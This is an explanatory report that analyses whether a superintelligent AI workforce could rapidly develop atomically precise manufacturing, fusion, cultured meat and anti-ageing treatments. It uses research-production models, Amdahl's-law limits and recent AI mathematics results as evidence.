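# Technologies a superintelligence might unlock: atomically precise manufacturing, fusion power, cultured meat and treatments for ageing

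## The claim that superintelligence would bring new technologies quickly

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific research. No one has built one. Many writers on AI expect that within years of being built, one would deliver technologies that human researchers have pursued for decades. Candidates include atomically precise manufacturing, fusion power, cultured meat and treatments that slow or reverse ageing.

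The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest version of this claim. In a statement that the interviewer Vikas Shah reproduces on the website Thought Economics, Bostrom says that developments which "once seemed millennia away" could arrive soon after the transition to machine intelligence, because invention would be much faster. His short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) had already named advanced molecular manufacturing, medical nanotechnology and self-replicating space probes among the things a superintelligence could develop quickly. His 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, added cures for ageing.

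Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, imagines a vast population of superhuman AI agents doing research. In a passage quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), she expects them to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft "a year or two into this process". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more cautious about speed. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he guesses that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and that this could double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

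All three predictions are about how fast technology would advance once the AI exists, so a person can accept any of them and still think superintelligence is a century off. They differ on pace. Amodei is open to a thousand years of biological progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, because experiments and new hardware need a certain number of tries. He is writing about biology, but his reason would seem to apply just as well to molecular machines, and if it does, Cotra's year or two looks short.

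Neither of Bostrom's lists includes fusion power or cultured meat, and Amodei mentions energy and manufacturing only in passing. But the reasoning is general, so if it holds for self-replicating nanobots, it should also hold for fusion power stations and cultured meat. It is easier to check for these two because engineers and companies have already spent years trying to make them.

### Superintelligence and AGI

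In 2009, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a general intelligence that far outperforms the best human brains at every kind of thinking that matters. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a weaker standard, met by an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Bostrom and his colleagues used a similar standard in a survey of AI experts, which he described in the TED talk. They defined human-level machine intelligence as the ability to do almost any job at least as well as an adult human.

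People use "AGI" much more loosely in practice. In early 2026, Cotra told the 80,000 Hours podcast about a panel of investors, technologists and AI safety specialists. The moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do, and about seven of the ten panellists thought it would more likely than not arrive by 2030. Eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When Cotra asked about the tension between these answers, some of them retreated to a weaker definition, under which AGI had more or less arrived already. Someone who uses the word that way will naturally doubt that AGI leads to nanotechnology.

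Two other terms describe systems between ordinary AGI and superintelligence. Amodei's "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, runs as millions of copies, and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Cotra uses "top-human-expert-dominating AI", a term from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for a system that outperforms the best human expert at any task a person can do remotely on a computer.

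The intermediate levels are useful because nobody can model a superintelligence in detail. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, suggests starting with a billion AIs that each match top human experts. If those could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much smarter ones could too. If they could not, a superintelligence might still succeed, and we would have learned at most which extra ability it would need.

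### The four technologies

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is a proposed way to make objects on a large scale with every atom in a specified place. Older texts call it molecular manufacturing or molecular nanotechnology. Its advocates hope for very strong materials, medical devices smaller than a cell, and factories that build copies of themselves. Cotra, on 80,000 Hours, describes entities that replicate as fast as bacteria while doing useful work. Of the four technologies, APM is the furthest from anything that exists, and its arrival date depends the most on AI. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, a researcher with a relevant doctorate gives a "wild guess" of a 1–2% chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives in the next couple of decades without transformative AI.

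Fusion power would generate electricity from the energy that light atomic nuclei release when they join. Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which fuse into helium and a fast neutron at temperatures above a hundred million degrees. Advocates hope for steady power from a fuel supply that would last a very long time, without carbon emissions or the long-lived waste of today's nuclear reactors.

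Cultured meat is meat grown from animal cells in tanks. The industry calls it "cultivated", and newspapers often call it "lab-grown". The cells multiply in a growth medium, a liquid of nutrients and signalling proteins, and the producer harvests them as food. Companies can already do this on a small scale. The hope is to produce it in large volumes and as cheaply as farmed meat, without the slaughter and with far less land.

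Treatments for ageing would act on the processes that make a body frailer and more prone to disease, whereas ordinary medicine treats one disease at a time. Some would slow those processes, and others would reverse them to restore an old body to a younger state. The hoped-for gains vary enormously. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that rejuvenation could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At a constant risk, the average remaining life is one divided by the yearly risk, or roughly 1,400 years (1/0.0007). This assumption is an input to a model of when to launch superintelligence, and Bostrom offers no biological argument that medicine can achieve it. He also runs the model with a gain of only 20 years, for the case in which the underlying processes of ageing "for some reason remain unaddressed".

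### The argument in four premises

Epoch AI splits the claim in two: first AI gets much better very quickly, and then large numbers of such AIs build the technology within a few years. The second half contains several assumptions, and it helps to separate them. For any given technology, the full argument needs four premises:

1. The technology is physically possible.
2. What is missing is mainly knowledge and design.
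3. AI can supply far more research than humans do.
4. The remaining steps, such as experiments, factories and permission, do not take decades.

The consequences depend on which premise is false. If the first is false, the technology never arrives, however intelligent the AI is. If the third is false, progress continues at roughly the human pace. If the second or fourth is false, the technology is delayed, which could mean a few years or most of a century.

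**Physical possibility.** Bostrom restricts his claim to technologies consistent with the laws of physics. This is a weak filter, because it allows a great many things that nobody will ever find worth building. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a bolder claim in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that it is difficult to predict which technologies a superintelligence would unlock, but think it is easier to predict that those technologies would operate close to physical limits. Even if they are right, this does not establish whether any particular machine is possible.

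For ageing, Amodei points to drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, and to turtles that live 200 years. The rats are the better evidence. The turtles show that a vertebrate body can last that long, but their whole biology differs from ours, and nobody knows how much of the difference a treatment could copy. Amodei acknowledges there is no guarantee that people can keep extending their lives for as long as they want.

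Bostrom wrote in 2009 that human brain power is arguably the chief factor limiting the development of civilisation. In his TED talk, he supported this idea by comparing Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned 200 symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. Their last common ancestor lived only about 250,000 generations ago, too recently for evolution to have built much complicated new machinery. Fairly minor changes to the brain must therefore have taken us from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles. He concluded that further changes of that kind could have enormous consequences.

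The comparison shows that small differences in brains can matter hugely, but it is weaker evidence that a lack of intelligence is what limits technology now. In the same talk, Bostrom shrinks the age of the Earth to one year. On that scale, the human species is ten minutes old and the industrial era two seconds old. For nearly all of those ten minutes, people had much the same brains as Witten but no industry. They lacked accumulated knowledge, tools, materials and large populations. A superintelligence would start with the knowledge but would have to rely on existing laboratories and factories, at least at first.

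The advocates' strongest argument is that AI could add a great deal of research. Software is easy to copy, and each copy starts with all the knowledge of earlier copies. On Amodei's figures, even one million copies running at ten times human speed would do ten million years' worth of human thinking each year. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is based on a similar expectation, that a century of progress will happen within a decade. Sceptics answer that research on AI depends on experiments, which need computing power and real-world data, so adding artificial researchers would not speed it up in proportion. Epoch AI finds rapid improvement in AI "quite plausible", or at least sees no bottleneck clearly strong enough to prevent it.

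At the end of 2026 there is no superintelligence, but AI systems do original research, especially in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in mid-2026 that computers extending human knowledge was rapidly going "from remarkable to unremarkable". His example was a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, open since 2008, about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. A system from the start-up Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run. Amodei had written in January that powerful AI might be one to two years away, as Fortune (2026) reported.

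Mathematics is the easiest case for the argument, because a proof needs no reactor, cell culture or patient. Success in mathematics therefore supports the third premise but is almost no evidence about the fourth.

Cotra expects AI to outperform every human expert at remote work in the early 2030s. She thinks such systems could first direct human workers to build robots, and within perhaps a year or two control enough machinery to run the chip factories and gather the raw materials needed to make more AI. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra considers it plausible that within five to ten years an AI population could survive and grow without any humans. The journalist Timothy B. Lee believes this might never happen. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate the shortcomings of today's humanoid robots and the importance of tacit knowledge, such as manual skills that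 workers never write down.

The dispute extends to economic growth. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra for 80,000 Hours, said informed opinion ranges from an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year to a peak above 1,000% a year. Those who expect little change note that rich economies have grown at about 2% a year for a century or more, and that electrification, television, computers and the internet caused no visible jump in the statistics. They also point to a long line of failed predictions of revolution. Those who expect explosive growth look back 10,000 years. Growth in 3000 BC was perhaps 0.1% a year, so it has accelerated a great deal before, and they think AI and robots that make more AI and robots could speed it up again. In their view, the sceptics assume there will be bottlenecks without measuring them.

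Rapid economic growth would not guarantee that any particular technology arrives quickly. An economy could grow tenfold and still lack a working treatment for ageing if the trials take long enough. Regulators or a wary public can also delay a product that works.

Different premises are in doubt for each of the four technologies, so a conclusion about one tells us little about the others. Fusion is known to be possible, since the Sun runs on it and laboratories produce it, and the open questions are about engineering, construction time and cost. Cultured meat also exists, but it is uncertain whether any design could produce it cheaply. For atomically precise manufacturing, even the first premise is disputed. Treatments for ageing most directly challenge the fourth premise, because people age slowly and trials have to wait for the results.

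Epoch AI complains that almost no one does such work. It proposes that researchers pick a technology and define it concretely, state their assumptions about the AI (how many workers, how fast, with what physical equipment), and then estimate how long development would take. It could think of only one public example, a study by Damon Binder of how fast an economy with abundant robot labour could expand its solar power. He estimated a doubling time on the scale of weeks.

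## Measuring a discovery's difficulty in years of human research

How much a vast AI workforce would speed up a technology depends on how much research the technology still needs. A natural unit for this is the researcher-year, the work one trained human researcher does in a year. In their Forethought paper, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that there are roughly ten million working researchers, so humanity does about ten million researcher-years of research a year across all fields.

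A discovery that needs 200,000 researcher-years would take 5,000 people 40 years. If AI raised the workforce 200-fold, to a million, and output rose in proportion, the wait would fall to 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. In practice, the researchers would get in each other's way, duplicate work and chase less promising leads. The table shows what happens if useful effort is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power below 1.

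| How the number of researchers counts | Speed-up from 200 times as many | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| In full | 200 times | 0.2 years |
| To the power 0.75 | 53 times | 0.75 years |
| As its square root | 14 times | 2.8 years |
| As its fourth root | 3.8 times | 10.6 years |

The longest estimate is about fifty times the shortest, even though every row assumes the same discovery and workforce. The 200,000 figure is also invented. For a real technology, a forecaster has to estimate both how much work remains and how much crowding reduces researchers' productivity.

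### The idea production function

Economists describe the effect of crowding with an idea production function, a formula for how quickly technology improves given the research that goes into it. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this one:

g = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which economists usually infer from productivity (how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital), and g is its yearly growth rate. S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for crowding, which economists call "stepping on toes". A value of 1 means no crowding, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, as in the second row of the table. The exponent β (beta) accounts for "fishing out", in which researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work.

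They set β at 2.4, so each time the level of technology doubles, the same researchers produce only about a fifth as much growth as before (2^2.4 is about 5.3). Restoring the old pace takes about nine times as many researchers. Growth has continued because the number of researchers has risen by about 4% a year. With that increase, growth in the formula settles at λ × 4% ÷ β, or 1.25% a year.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

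The evidence for fishing out comes mainly from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). For each industry, the paper divides the growth rate of a measure of progress by the effective number of researchers. Its best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of computer chip density roughly every two years. Sustaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

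Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article critical of that conclusion, gives more of the figures. Chip density grew steadily by about 35% a year, while output per researcher fell by about 7% a year between 1971 and 2014. Yields of the main US crops grew by about 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, while research on them grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Bloom and his colleagues found the same pattern in medicine. Across the US economy, research effort has risen about 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

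Here, "harder to find" means that each researcher produces a smaller percentage improvement than earlier researchers did, even if the absolute improvement is larger. Today's chip researchers, for example, add far more transistors in a year than their predecessors did in 1971. The forum post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* accepts the finding in this sense, but adds that people have also become better at finding ideas. Its author thinks this improvement has generally outweighed the increasing difficulty over the long run, which is why growth has accelerated through most of history.

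The more serious objection is that Bloom and his colleagues measure crop yields and chip densities rather than ideas, and these also depend on whether anybody uses the ideas. If plant breeders produced better seeds but farmers didn't buy them, yields would stall and the breeders would look unproductive. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, therefore counted patents, using 45 years of records for all US firms. They found that patents per unit of research spending had not fallen. Asterisk reports that the average firm's ratio rose by 50% from 1977, but the data are noisy enough that the rise is uncertain. "Breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, tripled per dollar of research.

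Patent counts are also an imperfect measure of ideas, because firms can start to patent more readily without becoming more inventive. The breakthrough measure partly addresses this problem. But the stock market's valuation of the average patent fell over the same period, which could mean that markets reward good inventions less or that the inventions are worth less.

The dispute helps the argument about superintelligence less than it seems to. If Fort and her colleagues are right, extra AI researchers would find plenty of new ideas, but the main thing holding growth back has been the difficulty of getting inventions into widespread use, which more invention does not directly fix.

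### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the formula to estimate how much research it would take to fit a hundred years of progress, at the recent rate, into ten. Multiplying the number of researchers by 21.5 would immediately make progress ten times faster, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. Fishing out would also happen ten times faster, so the number of researchers would have to grow by 40% a year, instead of 4%, to maintain that pace. Ten years of such growth would multiply the number of researchers by about another 29, bringing research effort to roughly 620 times today's level.

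They then estimate how much research AI could supply, starting from the point at which AI does as much research as all humans together. In their conservative scenario, shortages of electric power have stopped developers from training larger models. Better algorithms still multiply research effort by 2.5 a year, and more computing power for running the AI doubles it each year. Together, these multiply research effort by 5 a year, or by about ten million over a decade. In their aggressive scenario, where AI speeds up its own improvement, research effort grows by a factor of a hundred trillion over a decade.

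The conservative supply of ten million is far more than the required 620, and putting it into the formula gives over 300 years of progress in the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse then round the requirement up to 1,000 and multiply it by ten to allow for experiments and equipment, and the conservative supply is still a thousand times larger. (Later in the paper they give the conservative figure as ten billion, which doesn't fit their own growth rate, but the larger number isn't necessary for the argument.) They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

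AI research effort would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year for ten years to meet the 10,000-fold requirement. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that in early 2025 it was growing at least 25-fold a year, with a factor of 10 from models becoming cheaper to run and a factor of 2.5 from more computing power. The price of running a model of roughly constant ability had fallen about 500-fold in under three years.

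The web version of Forethought's paper adds that the returns to making models larger may be diminishing. Overall progress has shown little sign of slowing since then. The paper cited a doubling time of about seven months for the length of task that AI can complete, and that doubling time has since shortened. The actual supply could be far below the estimate and still be enough, provided that AI reaches parity with human researchers.

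**Crowding.** MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that λ is 0.75, following Bloom and his colleagues. This could be too low for AI. Ekerdt and Wu, whom MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, argue that about half of the apparent crowding among humans is due to a fall in average ability as research recruits beyond the most talented people. Copies of an AI would not become less able as their number grew. But a million copies of one model may produce more similar ideas than a million people would, and so duplicate more work.

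A bigger problem is that the formula is based on data covering a roughly 20-fold rise in research effort since 1930, but the argument applies it to a ten-million-fold rise. Quite different curves can look alike over a 20-fold range. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit Phil Trammell with one alternative, in which progress depends on the logarithm of research effort. They set this curve so that a small increase in researchers today has the same effect as in the original formula. Without fishing out, ten million times the effort makes progress about 180,000 times faster under the original formula and about 13 times faster under Trammell's. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear" under this version, especially when fishing out is included.

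In the worked example, with 200 times as many researchers, the discovery would take nine months at a power of 0.75 but about eight years on the logarithmic curve. The uncertainty about which curve is right seems to me larger than the uncertainty about AI supply.

**Equipment and experiments.** Wages make up about 70% of US research spending, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a version in which thinking counts for 70% of research effort, and physical labour and equipment for 30%. If the physical part doesn't grow, thinking has to increase about 7,400-fold instead of 620-fold, which is within their allowance of 10,000. But this version assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment, which is doubtful for work like drug trials, where researchers have to wait for patients.

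MacAskill and Moorhouse average progress across fields, and they point out that a century of progress could happen in a decade even with none in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy subjects advanced enough. Averaging makes their conclusion easier to defend but much less informative about any one technology, since a reader could accept it and still expect treatments for ageing to take fifty years.

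### What decades of failure show

The production function describes how research turns into progress, but not how much research a particular discovery still needs. People often judge that by past efforts. For example, they infer that fusion power must be extremely hard because physicists have worked on it since the 1950s and no power station runs on it.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing in 2014 for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this kind of reasoning more exact. The difficulty of an economical fusion reactor is the first example in his essay. He imagines that each problem has a threshold, D, and that researchers solve it once their total effort reaches D and not before. For many problems we don't know D even to the nearest factor of ten. He suggests spreading our belief evenly over the orders of magnitude between a lowest plausible difficulty, x, and a highest, y. The chance of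 success by the time total effort reaches z is then:

ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

On this model, every doubling of total effort has the same chance of solving the problem. If researchers have already put in effort z without success, we rule out difficulties below z and redistribute the probability over the rest.

If a field has already put 100,000 researcher-years into a problem that might need anything up to a billion, the next doubling of total effort has about a 7.5% chance of solving it, and a 200-fold increase has a 58% chance. This is probably the best simple case for expecting a lot from AI, because a huge AI workforce could complete many doublings in a few years, while human researchers might take decades over each one. But if the highest plausible difficulty is a hundred times greater, the 58% falls to 38%, and nobody has a good way to choose that upper limit. These probabilities also depend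 on the assumption that a solution exists.

Cotton-Barratt also notes that some projects combine a puzzle of unknown difficulty with a large, predictable job, which has to be done even if the puzzle turns out to be easy. A power station is a good example, because someone still has to build it. He warns against judging by partial progress, because a field can solve nine of its ten sub-problems and still have nearly all of the difficulty left in the tenth.

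In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson examines how much a long record of failure should lower the estimated chance of achieving AGI. He treats each year of research, or each percentage increase in total researcher-years, as a trial that might have succeeded. One of his settings gives AGI a 1 in 300 chance in 1956, the first year of serious research, and 65 years of failure lower that yearly chance only to 1 in 365. A starting chance of 1 in 2 would have fallen to 1 in 67. The result therefore depends mostly on the starting guess, which Davidson acknowledges is highly subjective. His own estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 ranged from 1% to 18%, with a central estimate of 8%.

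That 8% now looks low. Davidson deliberately left out direct evidence of how close AI researchers were to their goal, and such evidence has since proved very important. A commenter on the *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* suggested also applying the method to "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy each year. The method could give a starting estimate, but a biologist's knowledge of what the treatments do should quickly outweigh it.

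A problem may stay unsolved for a long time because it is very hard, because few people have worked on it, or because they lacked a tool they needed. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, shows how much difference a tool can make. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to match one year of its output. At 2,000 hours per researcher per year, those hours amount to 150 million researcher-years.

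The estimate is hard to believe, since it implies nearly two million people working on protein structures for 80 years, and AlphaFold's predictions don't replace everything a laboratory measurement provides. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, anyone who had measured the task's difficulty in researcher-years before AlphaFold would have been badly wrong, because they would have assumed it had to be done the old way.

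### Past effort in the four fields

Comparable headcounts for the four fields are hard to find, but their histories differ enough to rank them roughly by research effort. Fusion has had by far the largest dedicated effort, with government programmes in several countries since the 1950s and experimental machines that cost billions of dollars. Research on the basic biology of ageing is also decades old, though most medical funding goes to individual diseases. Cultured meat is a young field. Mark Post presented the first cultured hamburger in 2013, and most of the companies were founded later. Very few people have ever worked full time on atomically precise manufacturing. Governments have spent heavily on "nanotechnology", but mostly on materials, chemistry and electronics.

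Even with good headcounts, it would be unclear whose work to include. Engineers who improve superconducting magnets for hospital scanners may help fusion, and drug companies learned to grow animal cells in tanks long before anyone tried to sell them as food. Cancer biologists study processes that also matter in ageing. The choice of whom to include could easily change the estimate of a field's past effort by a factor of ten.

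Still, the rough order affects what we should infer from failure. Fusion's long history is evidence that a fusion power station is difficult to build, at least with the tools physicists have had. The absence of molecular factories is much weaker evidence of difficulty, because so few people have tried to build them.

The amount of past research in a field also affects how much AI might add. If a million AI researchers spent a year on a field with 200,000 researcher-years behind it, total effort would rise sixfold, which is between two and three doublings. In a field with only 1,000, the same work would double total effort about ten times. On Cotton-Barratt's model, the neglected field gains far more. This is a reason to take atomically precise manufacturing more seriously than its slow progress suggests, but only if physics allows the technology.

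### Estimating one technology at a time

In a July 2026 Epoch AI proposal that states their own views, JS Denain and Anson Ho suggest estimating how long one technology would take to develop under stated assumptions about AI. This approach avoids guessing difficulty from past effort. They illustrate how concretely researchers should define the technology with a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. One might assume AI systems that can replace any remote worker, each running on a single H100, a widely used AI chip. Researchers could then change the assumptions, for instance by making the AI a hundred times faster, and see whether the estimate changes.

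The definition matters at least as much for the technologies in this report's title. Cultured hamburgers already exist, but none is as cheap as beef, so whether cultured meat has been achieved depends on whether the definition includes a price. An estimate for fusion depends on whether the goal is a reactor that produces electricity or one that can compete with other power stations.

Denain and Ho are wary of shortcuts that rely on biological comparisons. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply quickly, but it is weak evidence about what AI could build.

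The approach extends exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out whether a machine that nobody can yet build could work, and how well. K. Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems* is the main example for atomically precise manufacturing. Denain and Ho quote the jibe that exploratory engineering is "the trick that never works", and respond with two cases where it succeeded.

In 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. In the equation he derived, a rocket's gain in speed equals its exhaust speed times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. With an exhaust speed of 4.4 kilometres per second, which liquid hydrogen and oxygen can reach, the fuelled rocket must weigh about 13 times as much as the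 empty one, ignoring gravity and air resistance on the way up. With 1 kilometre per second, which is generous for gunpowder, it must weigh over 70,000 times as much. Tsiolkovsky could therefore rule out gunpowder and recommend liquid fuel without building anything.

Arthur C. Clarke anticipated communications satellites by about 19 years. He saw that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole world.

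Denain and Ho admit that they picked these examples to make their point, and that the record might look much worse if we could see the failed attempts. The bias is probably large. People remember Tsiolkovsky because rockets worked, and few would remember an equally careful design for a machine that didn't. A fair test would collect every detailed proposal from some period before looking at the results, then count how many worked. Some would have no result yet. For example, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg combined a probe design from the 1980s with a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the reachable universe.

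Both successes also had unusually firm foundations. Tsiolkovsky and Clarke relied on Newton's mechanics, which astronomers had tested for two centuries, and their conclusions depended on a few quantities they could calculate. A design with thousands of interacting parts, or one that relies on the behaviour of living cells, has many more places where a mistake could go unnoticed.

Tsiolkovsky and Clarke are evidence that careful people can sometimes establish what is possible decades in advance, but their calculations could not have told them when the technology would arrive. Denain and Ho rightly say that showing a plausible route is easier than giving a date, yet the last step of their own proposal requires estimating a length of time. Neither historical case shows that anyone can say how many years an AI workforce would need to build a technology.

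## What faster thinking can and cannot speed up

Millions of artificial researchers would still have to wait for cells to grow and for ethics committees to meet. Amodei describes this problem using the economic idea of marginal returns. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so if it has run out of planes, the marginal return to hiring more pilots is zero. He suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

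He lists five things that can hold research back when intelligence is plentiful:

1. The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and hardware have their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last result.
2. Missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. A superintelligence might do little better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
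3. Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are so chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead.
4. Constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.
5. Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Only the last of these is absolute. Amodei expects the others to slow AI down a great deal at first, and then less as it finds ways round them. It might use cells in a dish to learn what used to require live animals, or help redesign the system of clinical trials. But these workarounds also take time. Before researchers can rely on results from cells in a dish, they have to show that those results predict what happens in the animal, which means running both kinds of experiment for a while.

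Amodei also expects AI to keep improving itself, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will limit what the extra intelligence can do. This is a judgement he doesn't derive from anything. Someone who expects a superintelligence to invent far better instruments within months could accept his whole list and still expect much faster progress than he does.

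### The limit on the speed-up

Suppose a project lasts a time T, and a share f of that time is thinking. If thinking becomes k times faster, it takes fT/k instead of fT. Everything else still takes (1 − f)T. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives the speed-up:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/k)

If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project's time, faster thinking alone can never speed up the project by more than a factor of 1/(1 − f). A project that is half thinking can therefore become at most twice as fast. This limit follows from Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

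| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| Two thirds | 2.5 times | 2.9 times | 3 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, apply the same reasoning to a hypothetical three-year biomedical project. The project has 24 months of mental work, 9 months of laboratory work that robots could speed up, and 3 months of biological waiting that nobody could shorten. Making the mental work a hundred times faster cuts the total from 36 months to about 12. If robots also do the laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, a tenth of the original time. Biological waiting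 takes up 3 of those months, so even perfect AI and robots could save only another 0.6.

The factors of 100 and 25 come from the upper range of published results, which mostly concern single tasks under favourable conditions. In one, an AI system wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes, a job that takes human editors 10 to 40 hours. Hebenstreit and colleagues also surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led, which had lasted six years on average, with 73% of the time spent on mental work. Seven of the eight thought a 25-fold speed-up in carrying out experiments was too optimistic, and seven thought the same about a 100-fold speed-up in generating hypotheses. The survey is tiny and dates from 2025. AI has improved a lot at reasoning since then, so the researchers' doubts about speeding up experiments probably deserve more weight than their doubts about hypotheses.

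The split between mental and physical work also overstates how much AI could speed up a project, because it counts getting ethics approval and publishing the results as mental work. Ethics approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on it per round. An AI could fill in the forms in seconds and still wait months for an answer. If 6 of the 24 months were this kind of waiting, thinking a hundred times faster would only halve the length of the project.

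Adding workers has a similar limit, because it cannot shorten a project's serial time, which is the time taken by steps that must each wait for the one before. Ten rounds of animal experiments, each lasting three months and designed from the results of the last, take two and a half years however many laboratories work on them.

The formula only covers faster thinking, but a superintelligence would also think better. With a thousand laboratories and a better plan, it might learn enough from each round of experiments to need four rounds instead of ten, and finish in a year. If better planning cut the non-thinking half of a project to a quarter of its length, the maximum speedup would rise from two times to eight times. The case for rapid progress in experimental fields therefore depends mostly on how far AI can reduce the need for experiments.

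### Mathematics in autumn 2026

In mathematics, f is close to 1. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents, all running an unreleased model, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours. Before that, nearly 100 agents had solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The company told reporters that the Navier–Stokes effort cost "millions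 of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, one agent would have needed about a hundred years to do the same work. The search divided well among many agents. Different groups tried different approaches, and OpenAI's staff used another AI tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others.

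The 88 hours don't include a lot of earlier work. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which gave them decades of published mathematics. OpenAI also started only after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the great open problems. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the Euler equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied this and said its Euler proof was completely different, although its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to theirs. Even if Buckmaster is right, a few days is a very short time to get from a promising method to a complete proof.

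Results like these are strong evidence that AI can speed up work that consists only of thought, but they are much weaker evidence about other fields. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) explains why. AI can check a candidate solution in mathematics at almost no cost, often as soon as it has produced one, whereas each test in biomedicine is slow and expensive and only partly answers the question. A thousand attempts made one after another take about 17 hours if each lasts a minute, but about 19 years if each lasts a week.

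### Learning more from fewer experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the boldest case that intelligence can replace data. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit of information per second. The flickering stops after 4.2 million bits and starts again ten years later. Each message is one frame of a film from another universe, and after a handful of frames, physicists have worked out much of how that universe behaves. The aliens who sent the film experience time far more slowly than humans do, so humanity represents the superintelligence.

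Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that the amount of data limits what anyone can deduce, since one bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities. Even so, twenty perfectly informative bits could single out one possibility in a million, and a single frame of the alien film contains millions of bits.

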